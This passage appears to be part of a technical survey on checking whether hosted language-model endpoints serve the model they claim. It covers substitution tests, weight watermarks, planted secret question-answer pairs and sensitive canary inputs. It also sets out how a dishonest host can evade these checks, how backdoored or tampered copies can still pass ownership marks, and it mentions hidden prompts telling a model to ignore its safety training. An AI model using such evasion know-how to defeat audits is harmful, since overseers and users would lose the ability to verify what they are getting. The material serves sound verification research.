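Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over all substitution rates from 0% to 100%. A test that flagged 5% of endpoints at random would score 0.05. Against 4-bit copies of three small models, the rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64, and the MMD test, with the same number of endpoint queries, scored between 0.21 and 0.63. Against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test scored 0.05, no better than random flagging. It scored much higher, 0.86 to 0.90, against hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training. LLMmap's queries, by design, largely miss such changes.

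Scoring tokens also avoids some false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged it every time and the rank test 19% of the time. The service had dropped the space at the start of every answer, which shifted every later character by one position and disrupted the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. After they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time.

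### Partial substitution

The MMD formula shows how much harder detection becomes when a host diverts only some requests. If a share ρ goes to a substitute with distribution R, the endpoint's answers follow the mixture Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR, and

MMD(P, Q) = ρ² MMD(P, R).

With 20% substitution, the distance is 4% of its value with full substitution. The random noise in the estimate stays about the same, so the overseer needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the difference.

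Cai and colleagues observed this drop when they mixed answers from 8-bit copies of Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B with answers from the originals. Model Equality Testing easily detected the copies when they supplied all the answers. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it was no better than flagging endpoints at random.

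Other ways of judging the text, such as writing-style classifiers and benchmark scores, were no more sensitive. The classifiers had near-chance accuracy on 8-bit copies. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit copy scored higher than the original. A host can also blame a low score on its temperature setting if it doesn't disclose that setting.

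### Honest hosts that look different

Honest hosts can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so an overseer can't rely on simply comparing texts. Cai and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, sending 100 prompts to several hosts and running the same prompts on their own computers. The answers never matched exactly. They also compared log-probabilities on two kinds of graphics card and under different serving software. The values for the first 20 tokens varied even though they controlled the whole setup. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability tracking partly avoids this problem by comparing an endpoint's log-probabilities with its own earlier ones.

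Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) showed in *The Silent Hyperparameter* that serving software alone can change a model's answers. They ran the same weights with the same sampling settings on several popular programs. Commercial platforms add further components that outsiders can't see. In the first version of their paper, Cai and colleagues called log-probability comparison the strongest software method, but said it wasn't accurate enough. In the NeurIPS 2025 version, they concluded that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable" and recommended secure hardware.

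A host's settings change a model's output more than rounding does. A host may use a different default temperature, discard improbable tokens before sampling, or add its own system prompt. It may also apply a presence or repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the answer already contains. Hosts often don't document these choices. When Gao and colleagues changed only the temperature, from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, their test detected the change 97% to 100% of the time, more often than it detected most quantized copies.

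An overseer who compares an endpoint with one exact configuration will therefore accuse many honest hosts. Raising the threshold until every acceptable configuration passes also lets small substitutions pass. Most of the error in these tests comes from this trade-off. Collecting more answers doesn't remove it, because a larger sample makes an honest host's unusual temperature stand out just as clearly as a substituted model.

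### Allowing for legitimate settings

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) tests the null hypothesis that some configuration in a set C of legitimate configurations would produce the endpoint's answers. This is a composite null, because it covers more than one distribution. Gao and colleagues used a small one when they accepted two levels of precision. The set in *API-TAIL* has 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the model and type of request. They cover various temperatures, token cut-offs, penalties and precisions, and a default system prompt.

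A new temperature or penalty makes all the answers in a batch somewhat more or less likely under the reference model. Partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and adds a few that are very unlikely. Because of this difference, the overseer can correct for the shift in the whole batch and then count the outliers.

To measure surprise, the overseer runs the reference model over each returned answer. At token t, let q_{t,T} be the reference model's probabilities at temperature T. The surprisal of the token that the endpoint returned is s_t(T) = −log q_{t,T}(y_t). Let H_t(T) be the average surprisal the reference model would produce at that point, and σ_t²(T) its variance. The answer's standardized surprisal is

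z(T) = Σ_t (s_t(T) − H_t(T)) / √(Σ_t σ_t²(T)).

In the earlier two-token example with probabilities of 73% and 27%, the surprisals are 0.31 and 1.31, their average is 0.58 and the variance is 0.20. In an answer with ten such choices, z is 0.2 if the less likely token appears three times, about as often as expected, and 3.8 if it appears eight times. An answer from the reference model will rarely score above 3.

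The overseer doesn't know the host's temperature, so the program estimates one from the answers. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero. This value, T̂, is an effective temperature. It also includes part of the effect of penalties and system prompts, so it may differ from the host's actual setting.

The program then counts the answers that are still surprising:

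K = number of answers with z(T̂) > 3.

For each configuration in C, the overseer generates answers locally, simulates many honest audits, and finds the count that 95% of them do not exceed. The threshold τ is the highest of these counts, and the endpoint fails if K > τ. For 200 answers, τ was between 5 and 8.

The test's power depended on how the temperature was fitted. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, gives more weight to answers with more variance. It produced nearly the same temperatures but left more outliers under honest penalties and system prompts, which raised the threshold. On long answers from Qwen, the threshold rose from 5 to 10, and power against 10% substitution fell from 0.69 to about 0.06.

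### How well *API-TAIL* works

Mei and colleagues tested endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it on OpenRouter. They used short answers of up to 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, and longer ones of up to 400 tokens with each host's default settings. They classed 26 endpoints as plain and honest because the hosts claimed at least 8-bit weights or stated no precision, documented no added system prompt, and responded to changes in temperature. Nobody inspected the weights, so "honest" is an assumption. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on all 26 endpoints. If some of the hosts were cheating, the rate for the honest ones would still be at most 0.069, but the test would have missed the cheating.

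To test substitution, the researchers mixed real answers from other models with locally generated answers from the claimed model. The table gives the statistical power when the substitute answered 10% of 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
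| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings, a large improvement on the earlier methods. When Mei and colleagues calibrated versions of the MMD test and the rank test to accept the same configurations, both had zero power against the previous Qwen release on short answers and against the smaller Gemma model. The researchers had to adapt both tests to the 200-request budget, which may have put the tests at a disadvantage. But even with its usual ten answers per prompt, the MMD test had zero power against the two Qwen substitutes the researchers tried.

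The three weak results all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. An overseer would want to detect a host quietly going back to an older version like this. Doubling the budget to 400 requests raised the two low figures for short answers to 0.62 and 0.71. It didn't help with long answers from the developer's own platform, where power never exceeded 0.07 even with 25% substitution. The same release was much easier to detect from a third-party host, so the platform's default settings are probably part of the explanation, though Mei and colleagues don't identify the cause.

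The test can flag honest hosts when their configurations are missing from C. Without the penalties in C, it flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of short-answer audits. Earlier work by the same researchers had found that this endpoint applies a presence penalty of about 1.5. Another Qwen host openly adds its own system prompt, and the full test flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. The overseer would have to ask that host for the prompt and add it to C, or accept the alarm as correct, since the overseer may want to detect added system prompts.

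With a broad list, the test also accepts changes that some overseers would reject. C includes 8-bit and 4-bit copies, and three Qwen endpoints running 4-bit weights passed almost every audit. Light fine-tuning that shifted every answer a little might also go undetected, because fitting the temperature could hide the shift. Mei and colleagues tested only substitution by other models, so their power figures don't show whether the method would detect tampering with the reference model itself.

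An audit takes little money or time if the auditor can run the claimed model. The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, and scoring the answers took between two and eight minutes on one graphics card.

### Testing without the reference weights

The rank test and *API-TAIL* both score answers with the model's own probabilities, so only the developer can run them on a closed model such as GPT-5. The MMD test needs only sample answers, so an overseer can use the developer's official endpoint as the reference. Zhang and colleagues did this in their audit of shadow APIs, using questions from four benchmarks. They found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on one service differed from the official versions on both mathematics and science questions. They warn that passing doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

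Short answers make this kind of comparison cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask an endpoint to choose from a fixed list of letters, numbers or colours. They repeat five such questions for a total of 250 requests and compare the frequencies with those from a trusted endpoint. Each question gives a p-value p_j, and the Cauchy combination test merges them. With equal weights for J questions, it calculates

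C = (1/J) Σ_j tan((0.5 − p_j)π)

and a combined p-value of about 0.5 − arctan(C)/π. If one question gives p = 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is 0.005. One revealing question is therefore enough, which helps because two models may agree on the rest.

Miao and colleagues report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit for the four models they priced. Their test gives an approximate false-alarm rate for each audit, which Bruckner's similar one-word fingerprints do not. But the calculation assumes that an honest endpoint matches the reference exactly. For some models, even minor configuration changes led to rejection, and the test can't distinguish these changes from substitution.

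An overseer can also estimate how much traffic a host diverts. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random numbers and strings and train a classifier to recognise answers that are unusual for the claimed model. Suppose 5% of the claimed model's own answers look unusual, 80% of a known substitute's do, and the overseer finds 27.5% at the endpoint. The estimated share of diverted requests is

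(0.275 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.30.

At this 30% rate, their method had a mean power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017. These figures cover only pairs of models whose answers differed enough for the test to be feasible. If the substitute isn't in the overseer's collection, the method gives only a lower bound on the share.

The same researchers compared pairs of hosts that offered the same model, and the method flagged 14 of the 15 pairs as different. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. A mismatch between two commercial hosts is therefore weak evidence that either one swapped the model, as with Bruckner's fingerprints.

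If no trusted endpoint exists, the overseer can compare hosts with one another. Gao and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 405B, which was too large for them to run. A host that differs from the rest deserves investigation, but the majority could all be running the same quantized copy. The overseer can also save an endpoint's answers and use them as the reference for later tests. This can reveal a later change, but not a substitution made before the answers were collected.

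## Watermarks in weights and secret answers trained into a model

Fingerprints and statistical tests rely on differences that models happen to have. A developer can instead put a secret in a model before releasing it and check for that secret later. One kind of secret is a weight watermark, which is a signal in the model's weights. Reading it usually requires access to the weights. Another kind is a planted pair, which is a secret question and the answer the developer trained the model to give. Anyone who knows the pair can check for it by asking the model the question.

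Interest in such marks comes mainly from theft. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed it was an internal model leaked by a customer's employee. The same year, the makers of Llama3-V withdrew their model and admitted that they had derived it from another team's without giving credit. In both cases the original developer needed to show where a model came from, even if somebody had since altered it, whereas an overseer usually needs to detect the alteration itself.

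### Writing bits into the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the first weight watermark and tried it on image classifiers. The owner picks one layer of the network and averages its weights into a list w of M numbers. The owner also picks a message of T bits, b₁ to b_T, and a secret matrix X with T rows and M columns of random numbers. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each weight by the matching entry in row j and adds up the results:

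bit j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji w_i ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

In an unmarked network these sums are as likely to be negative as positive, so the bits come out like coin flips. To make them spell the message, the owner adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

E(w) = E₀(w) − λ Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)],

where y_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_i X_ji w_i)).

E₀ is the ordinary training loss, and λ, which Uchida and colleagues set to 0.01, controls how strongly the message counts. Suppose three weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, and one row of X is 1, 2 and −1. The sum is 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.6, so the bit is read as 0. If that bit of the message should be 1, the penalty is 1.04, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. Once the weights reach 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the sum is 0.6, the bit is read as 1 and the penalty falls to 0.44.

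This works because a network has many more weights than it needs, so training can find values that both classify well and encode the message. With 256 bits in a layer of 576 averaged weights, the marked network misclassified 7.97% of test images and the unmarked one 8.04%. Changing a finished network's weights directly, without also training it on images, had raised the error rate to 10.57% by the time all 256 bits were correct.

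The watermark was hard to remove by accident. All 256 bits survived further training, even on a different collection of images. They also survived when the researchers set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero, and at 80% only two bits were wrong. Writing a second 256-bit watermark into the same small layer did more damage, flipping 30.9% of the original bits, but in a layer four times as large it flipped only 0.4%.

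The chance that an unrelated network matches a 64-bit message by accident is

2⁻⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰,

or about one in 18 quintillion. An owner who accepts up to three wrong bits has to count the extra ways of matching. There is 1 way to have no errors, 64 ways to have one, 2,016 to have two and 41,664 to have three, so the chance rises to 43,745 / 2⁶⁴, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. These figures hold for any unrelated network, whatever its weights, because the randomness is in X.

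They hold only if the owner fixed X and the message without seeing the network. A false claimant could take somebody else's network, draw a random X, and reverse the signs in every row that gives the wrong bit. All 64 bits would then match, and the matrix would still look random. An owner can rule this out by publishing a commitment to X and the message beforehand.

### SEAL

*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores a watermark in facts that a language model already completes correctly with high confidence, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Each fact holds one bit. Each layer of the model represents the word "Paris" as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. For every fact, the owner draws two random perpendicular directions, one for 0 and one for 1. The owner edits the weights so that the vector for "Paris" points towards the direction for the chosen bit, while the model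 still answers "France". Someone with the weights can read the bit by checking which of the two directions the vector is closer to.

Dai and colleagues argue that the mark will survive a thief's alterations because the thief will want the model to keep its knowledge. They tested this on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights by fine-tuning them, quantizing them to 8 bits, merging them with other versions, and training them to imitate other models. With access to the weights, they misread on average at most 0.95% of the mark's bits in every test.

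SEAL also has a black-box version, which reads the bits from the scores the model gives to a few chosen tokens. Dai and colleagues assume that most commercial services return such scores, but most endpoints in the OpenRouter survey did not return them. Altering a model also shifts these scores. Before Dai and colleagues corrected for the shift, they misread between 4.7% and 15.6% of the bits on five models. After the correction, they read two models perfectly and misread one bit in 64 on each of the other three.

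They nonetheless recommend claiming ownership only when every bit matches, which would mean giving up the claim on those three models. Accepting one wrong bit would preserve that claim, and the chance of an accidental match would still be only 65 / 2⁶⁴, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Dai and colleagues also discuss error-correcting codes, which add extra bits so that the owner can correct a few misread ones.

### Weight fingerprints that nobody planted

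Related models resemble each other even without a watermark. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, compare models by their gate matrices, which control how much of each signal passes through a layer. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure these amounts. The GATE fingerprint turns the largest singular values of each matrix into shares p_i that add up to 1, and calculates

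f = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i).

The value f is roughly the number of directions that matter. Four equal shares give f = 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give f = 1.2. The method averages f within each of eight groups of layers, from first to last, so eight numbers represent the whole model. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their eight numbers.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.0000 against both its instruction-tuned version and a heavily pruned copy. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.0000 against Hermes 3, a fine-tuned version from another developer. Among 14 unrelated pairs, the highest score was 0.23. On a larger set of 120 pairs, using a threshold of 0.9 identified 90% of the related pairs and wrongly matched 4 of the 90 unrelated ones.

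These eight numbers were not chosen at random, so a calculation like 2⁻⁶⁴ cannot bound the rate of false matches. He and colleagues had to measure that rate, and it could differ for another collection of models. A thief could also try to disguise the fingerprint. When the researchers changed the gate weights by 2% in carefully chosen directions, the score fell to 0.65, although the model also became noticeably worse at predicting text. Random changes of the same size left the score near 1.

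The scores of 1.0000 are strong evidence of descent, but they would worry an overseer. Instruction tuning greatly changes a model's behaviour, turning it from one that continues text into an assistant that follows requests, yet the score stayed at 1.0000. An overseer who can read the weights would therefore learn more by hashing the file.

### Secret questions with trained answers

An overseer or owner who can only send questions to a model needs a mark that shows up in its answers. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, planted such a mark in image classifiers with the technique attackers use to plant backdoors. They gave each of 100 abstract pictures a random label, such as "automobile" for one pattern of shapes, and mixed the pictures into the ordinary training images.

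The marked networks gave all 100 chosen labels. An unmarked network with ten categories gave 7 of them, and one with a hundred categories gave 1, about as many as guessing would produce. The marked networks' accuracy on ordinary images was within half a percentage point of the unmarked networks'.

Before anyone tests a network, the owner publishes a commitment to every picture and label. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitments, and a judge shows the pictures to the suspect network. Adi and colleagues require three security properties of such a scheme:

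- Unremovability: someone who knows the method but not the secret pairs can't remove the mark while keeping the network as accurate, unless they spend about as much as training a new one would cost.
- Unforgeability: someone who has seen only the published commitments can't use them to claim the network.
- Non-trivial ownership: nobody can prepare pairs in advance that will match a network they have never seen.

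They considered hashing the weights instead and rejected it, because a thief could change the hash with a little fine-tuning.

Once the owner opens the commitments, a thief can see the pairs and use further training to remove them from the network, so the owner may not be able to use them in later disputes. The owner can plant several sets and reveal one at a time, but planting too many makes the network less accurate. Adi and colleagues also sketch a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let the owner convince a judge that the answers match the commitments without revealing the pairs.

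Instructional Fingerprinting, published in 2024, brought planted pairs to large language models. The owner fine-tunes a model on a few confidential instructions, each with a fixed reply. When Dai and colleagues compared SEAL with other methods, they found that further fine-tuning largely erased the Instructional Fingerprinting pairs, and that the method then recognised the altered models about as well as random guessing. A missing reply is therefore weak evidence that a model is unrelated to the owner's.

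### Tying the answers to the questions

Any model gives some answer to every question, so a false claimant could also ask somebody else's model a few odd questions, write down the replies, and present the pairs as secrets planted long ago. A commitment published before the model's release would expose this, but an owner may not have made one.

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) takes the choice of answers away from the owner. The owner writes k questions and prepares a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A hash of each question together with all the others selects its answer from the list. In outline,

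answer to q_i = entry number H(q_i, q₁, …, q_k) mod 256,

where H is a cryptographic hash function. The owner then trains the model to give those answers. The questions themselves can be ordinary, and *EverTracer* (2025) contrasts these coherent, natural questions with the triggers used in Instructional Fingerprinting.

Including all the questions in each hash makes forgery much harder. Suppose a false claimant wants ten questions that already fit somebody else's model, and the model always answers from the list. If each hash covered only one question, the claimant could reword that question until its assigned answer matched the model's real one. This would take about 256 attempts per question, or 2,560 in total, which a computer could do in moments. When the questions are chained, rewording one changes the answers assigned to all ten, so all ten have to match at once. The chance of that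 is

256⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²⁵

for each set of questions the claimant tries. With only two questions, the chance would be 1 in 65,536, and a patient claimant would soon succeed. An owner therefore needs enough questions as well as the hash.

Even with chaining, a thief who holds the weights can train a second chain into the stolen copy. The owner and the thief could then both produce questions that get the expected secret answers from it. Adi and colleagues call this ownership piracy, and it is one reason for an owner to also publish a dated commitment.

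### The chance of a false claim

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) show how unlikely a model is to give a secret answer by accident when the secret is drawn at random. To detect whether someone had trained a language model on their dataset, they planted texts in it that pushed a model's weights in the same direction as training on the secret would have. The secret itself appeared nowhere in the data. It was enough for the planted texts to make up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

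The owner draws a secret answer y of |y| tokens at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, giving each token the same chance. The test then checks whether each secret token is among the model's ℓ most probable choices at its position, with the earlier secret tokens already in place. For a model that has never encountered the secret, the expected probability that every token passes is

(ℓ / V)^|y|.

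This follows because the owner draws each token of the answer independently and at random from V tokens. Whichever ℓ tokens the model favours at a position, the drawn token has a chance of ℓ/V of being among them, and these chances multiply across positions. This holds even if the model's output is strongly biased, as with models that keep giving 42 as a random number, because the owner chose the secret without regard to those biases.

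Take the vocabulary in the experiments, which had 49,136 tokens, and a secret answer of five tokens. Suppose an endpoint reveals its 20 most probable tokens at each position. The chance that an unrelated model passes is

(20 / 49,136)⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷.

If the test accepts only the single most probable token each time, the chance falls to (1 / 49,136)⁵, or about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴.

Fine-tuning may have weakened the mark, so that only some of the tokens still appear. The number that appear by chance follows a binomial distribution. With p = 20/49,136, the chance that at least three of the five appear is

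10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

about one in 1.5 billion. Even a damaged mark can therefore support a strong claim.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false match. An owner who tests a thousand unrelated models, or tries a thousand secrets on one model, is about a thousand times more likely to find one. This hardly matters when the chance per attempt is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷. But if the owner chooses the secret after seeing the model's answers, a match is certain. The calculation also fails when the secret is an ordinary phrase. "The capital is Paris" may be four tokens long, but an unrelated model is far more likely to produce it than four randomly chosen tokens.

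### A key outside the model

A fixed pair is no longer useful once an opponent has seen it. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed pairs with a rule that can produce many challenges. A trusted registry draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits (about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities), and a keyed hash turns it into starting weights for a small, separate encoder network. The encoder converts a text x into a scrambled input E(x), and the owner fine-tunes the language model to recover x from it. The encoder never becomes part of the language model, so a thief who copies the model's weights doesn't get it.

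In a dispute, a judge picks one of the registered texts, scrambles it and sends it to the suspect endpoint. If the reply is similar enough to the original text, the judge concludes that the suspect model derives from the owner's. The next dispute uses a different text, so thieves gain less by sharing the challenges they have seen. The owner also trains the model to add redundancy to its replies, so the judge can reconstruct the text if the host alters some words.

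Xiong and colleagues report that *iSeal* verified all 12 language models they tested under more than ten kinds of attack, including training the model to forget earlier challenges and editing its replies. They argue mathematically that a thief can't work out the rule from a few examples, but the argument assumes a simpler, linear encoder, and they extend it to realistic encoders by approximation. The scheme also depends on an honest judge and registry.

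*iSeal* is closer to a bank card's challenge-response authentication than fixed pairs are, because the key stays secret and each challenge is new. But the ability to respond is still in weights that the host can alter. Xiong and colleagues allow for a thief who has fine-tuned the model on unknown data, and they intend their judge to recognise the model anyway.

### A watermark confined to one language

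A mark can also be a slight bias spread over many ordinary answers. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) examines one such method, which Gloaguen and colleagues published earlier that year. The method builds on a technique for marking generated text. At each step, the technique uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" quarter and a "red" remainder. It then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount δ, so the model picks them more often.

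Normally the host's software adds this bias while the model runs. Gloaguen and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate the biased choices, which built the bias into the weights. They limited the bias to one subject area, French text in their experiments, and added a training term to keep other answers normal.

To check for the mark, the owner collects French answers, discards repeated phrases so as not to count the same evidence twice, and counts the green tokens. If N_G of the L tokens are green and the green share of the vocabulary is γ, the test calculates

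z = (N_G − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L).

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked model should produce about 250 green tokens in a thousand. If the owner finds 320, then z = 70 / 13.7 = 5.1, which an unmarked model would reach about once in 6 million tests.

The bias harmed the model's French more than the original evaluation had suggested. Gloaguen and colleagues used δ = 4. If the green tokens originally had a combined probability of 25%, this bias raises it to 95%, so a green token often replaces the best word. The marked model's accuracy on French benchmark questions fell only from 64% to 61%. But when Hwang and colleagues asked it to write stories in French, its average score from a language model judge fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Reducing δ to 2 helped, but perplexity was still more than twice as high as without the mark. At δ = 1, the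 mark became too weak to detect reliably after someone altered the model.

Hwang and colleagues improved this by raising a green token's score only when it was already close to the highest score. This leaves fewer marked tokens in each answer, but the owner can compensate by collecting more answers.

Every French answer carries some of this mark's signal, so an overseer could check answers that real users received, without sending the special questions that planted pairs require. If a host sent half of the French requests to an unmarked model, the excess of green tokens would halve, and the overseer would need about four times as much text to detect it. But the check would cover only French, so a host that learned this could send French requests to the marked model and all other requests to a different model.

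### Descent and integrity

These marks are all supposed to survive changes to the model, as are the fingerprints used to recognise stolen copies. Xu and colleagues list resistance to fine-tuning, pruning and merging among the properties of a good mark. Hwang and colleagues judge their mark by how well it can be detected after the most damaging of several alterations.

Adi and colleagues ask how much a network can change and still belong to its owner. In their experiments, they count it as the owner's if it performs well on the ordinary test images and gives the secret labels. A copy that an intruder has fine-tuned to add a backdoor could easily meet both conditions, so an overseer shouldn't trust a model just because its owner can rightly claim it.

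The table shows which conclusions would be true when different models answer the test.

| What answers the test | Does it show the mark? | "It derives from the marked model" | "It is the unaltered marked model" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The approved model | Yes | True | True |
| The approved model, fine-tuned to add a backdoor | Usually | True | False |
| An unrelated model | Almost never | False | False |
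| An unrelated model trained on leaked pairs | Yes | False | False |
| The approved model, as part of a relay | Yes | True | True only of the copy that answers the test |

The tiny probabilities calculated earlier apply to the unrelated model, and only while the pairs remain secret. They don't limit the chance that a tampered copy passes, which may be close to 1. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has tampered with the model. Suppose also that the mark appears in every intact copy and in 95% of tampered ones. If the endpoint shows the mark, the chance of tampering becomes

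0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) = 9.5%.

The overseer learns almost nothing about tampering from finding the mark. The same result would practically rule out an unrelated model if such a model had a one in 18 quintillion chance of showing the mark.

Someone who has stolen a model wants the mark to disappear so that the owner can't prove the theft, while someone deceiving an overseer wants the mark to appear even though a different or altered model is answering. Making the mark harder to remove therefore helps the owner prove theft, but it also makes a tampered copy more likely to fool the overseer.

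*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) found that a malicious host could evade verification under ten recently proposed schemes, usually completely, while keeping the model useful. This is a problem for owners when a host wants to hide their mark, but it doesn't show how easily a host could make a substitute model display one. Nasery and colleagues also assume that the host has no other model of equal quality to run, which is reasonable for a thief. A host deceiving an overseer may well have such a model, or may be content with a worse and cheaper one.

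The easiest approach for that host is often to alter the genuine model, because the planted answers may well survive. Making an unrelated model show the mark is harder, because the host has to learn the pairs of prompts and answers first. If the pairs are fixed, a single leaked list is enough for the host to train another model on them, just as the developer trained the original.

Planted pairs can still help an overseer rule out a cheap, unrelated substitute, as long as the pairs stay secret and the host can't relay them to a genuine copy. The overseer needs the developer's cooperation, because someone has to plant the pairs before the model is approved. Planting them afterwards would change the weights, and the overseer would have to evaluate the model again. Detecting tampering requires the opposite kind of mark, one that breaks when the weights change.

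## Canary inputs that reveal small changes to the weights

Unlike ownership marks, canary inputs are meant to react to any change in the model, and they don't require altering the model beforehand. The overseer finds inputs whose answers are highly sensitive to the weights, records the answers, and sends the same inputs again later.

Ordinary questions are poor canaries. When completing "The capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" a much higher score than any other token. "Paris" still scores far higher after light fine-tuning, so the overseer would see the same answer before and after.

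### Sensitive samples

The idea began with image classifiers. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, considered a customer who uploads a classifier to a cloud service, keeps a copy, and wants to know whether the service still runs the same weights. Let W be the weights and f(W, x) the classifier's output for image x. If someone changes the weights by a small amount Δw, the output changes by about

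f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x) ≈ (∂f/∂W) Δw.

The customer doesn't know Δw but can choose x. If the derivatives are large for some image, most small changes to the weights will have a visible effect on its output. The researchers therefore defined an image's sensitivity as

S(x) = ‖∂f/∂W‖²,

which is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. They started with an ordinary picture and adjusted its pixels step by step to increase S, while keeping it close to the original.

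One sensitive image may miss some changes to the weights. For example, a model with only two weights, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has sensitivity S = x₁² + x₂². If an intruder adds 0.01 to w₁, the output for the input (10, 1) rises by 0.1, but the output for (0, 10) doesn't change, although the two inputs are almost equally sensitive (101 and 100). Similarly, when a neuron in a real network outputs zero for an image, the weights that carry its signal onwards have no effect on the output. The customer therefore picks several images, each time choosing the one that activates the most neurons that no earlier image activated.

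The conference version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), includes a test on a face recognition network with a backdoor that made it identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as "A. J. Buckley". A customer who knew nothing about the glasses could still detect the attack, because inserting the backdoor had changed the weights. Checks with one sensitive image missed it 5.9% of the time, and checks with three images missed it less than once in 10,000 trials. Compression was harder to detect. Checks with one image missed it 49% of the time, and checks with eight images missed it 0.04% of the time.

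There were no false alarms, because an unaltered classifier always gave the same image the same label. An overseer of a language model can't rely on the same input always producing the same output.

### Sensitive inputs for language models

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, adapted sensitive samples to language models. To allow for random sampling, they recorded the original model's 50 most likely first tokens for each input. A check raises an alarm only if the endpoint returns a token outside that list.

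Calculating S for billions of weights takes a lot of time and memory, so they also needed a faster, less memory-intensive way to find the inputs. A language model's last layer computes each token's score as a weighted sum of numbers h₁ to h_m, which the earlier layers produce. The derivative of the score with respect to one of these weights is the number that the weight multiplies, so inputs that make the h values large make the scores sensitive to changes in the last layer. Bai and colleagues argue, under some assumptions about the network, that sensitivity in the other layers rises too. Searching for large h values instead of a large S cut the time per input by about 72% on average.

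The tests covered five models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. Some altered copies were fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, with or without a backdoor, and others were quantized to 8 or 4 bits. With five inputs, the method detected each kind of change at least 99.2% of the time. With one input, the detection rate was as low as 43.4%, for an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B.

Choosing inputs that differ from one another improved detection here too. In one backdoor test, two randomly chosen sensitive inputs detected the change 61.6% of the time, compared with 88.2% for two chosen to be far apart in the model's internal representation.

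The false-alarm rate was zero when the host sampled from at most the 50 most probable tokens, as expected from the way the list is made. When the host allowed 100 tokens, the rate was 11.2% with one input and 2.8% with five. This drop is odd because any one of the five inputs can set off the alarm, so adding inputs should not lower the rate.

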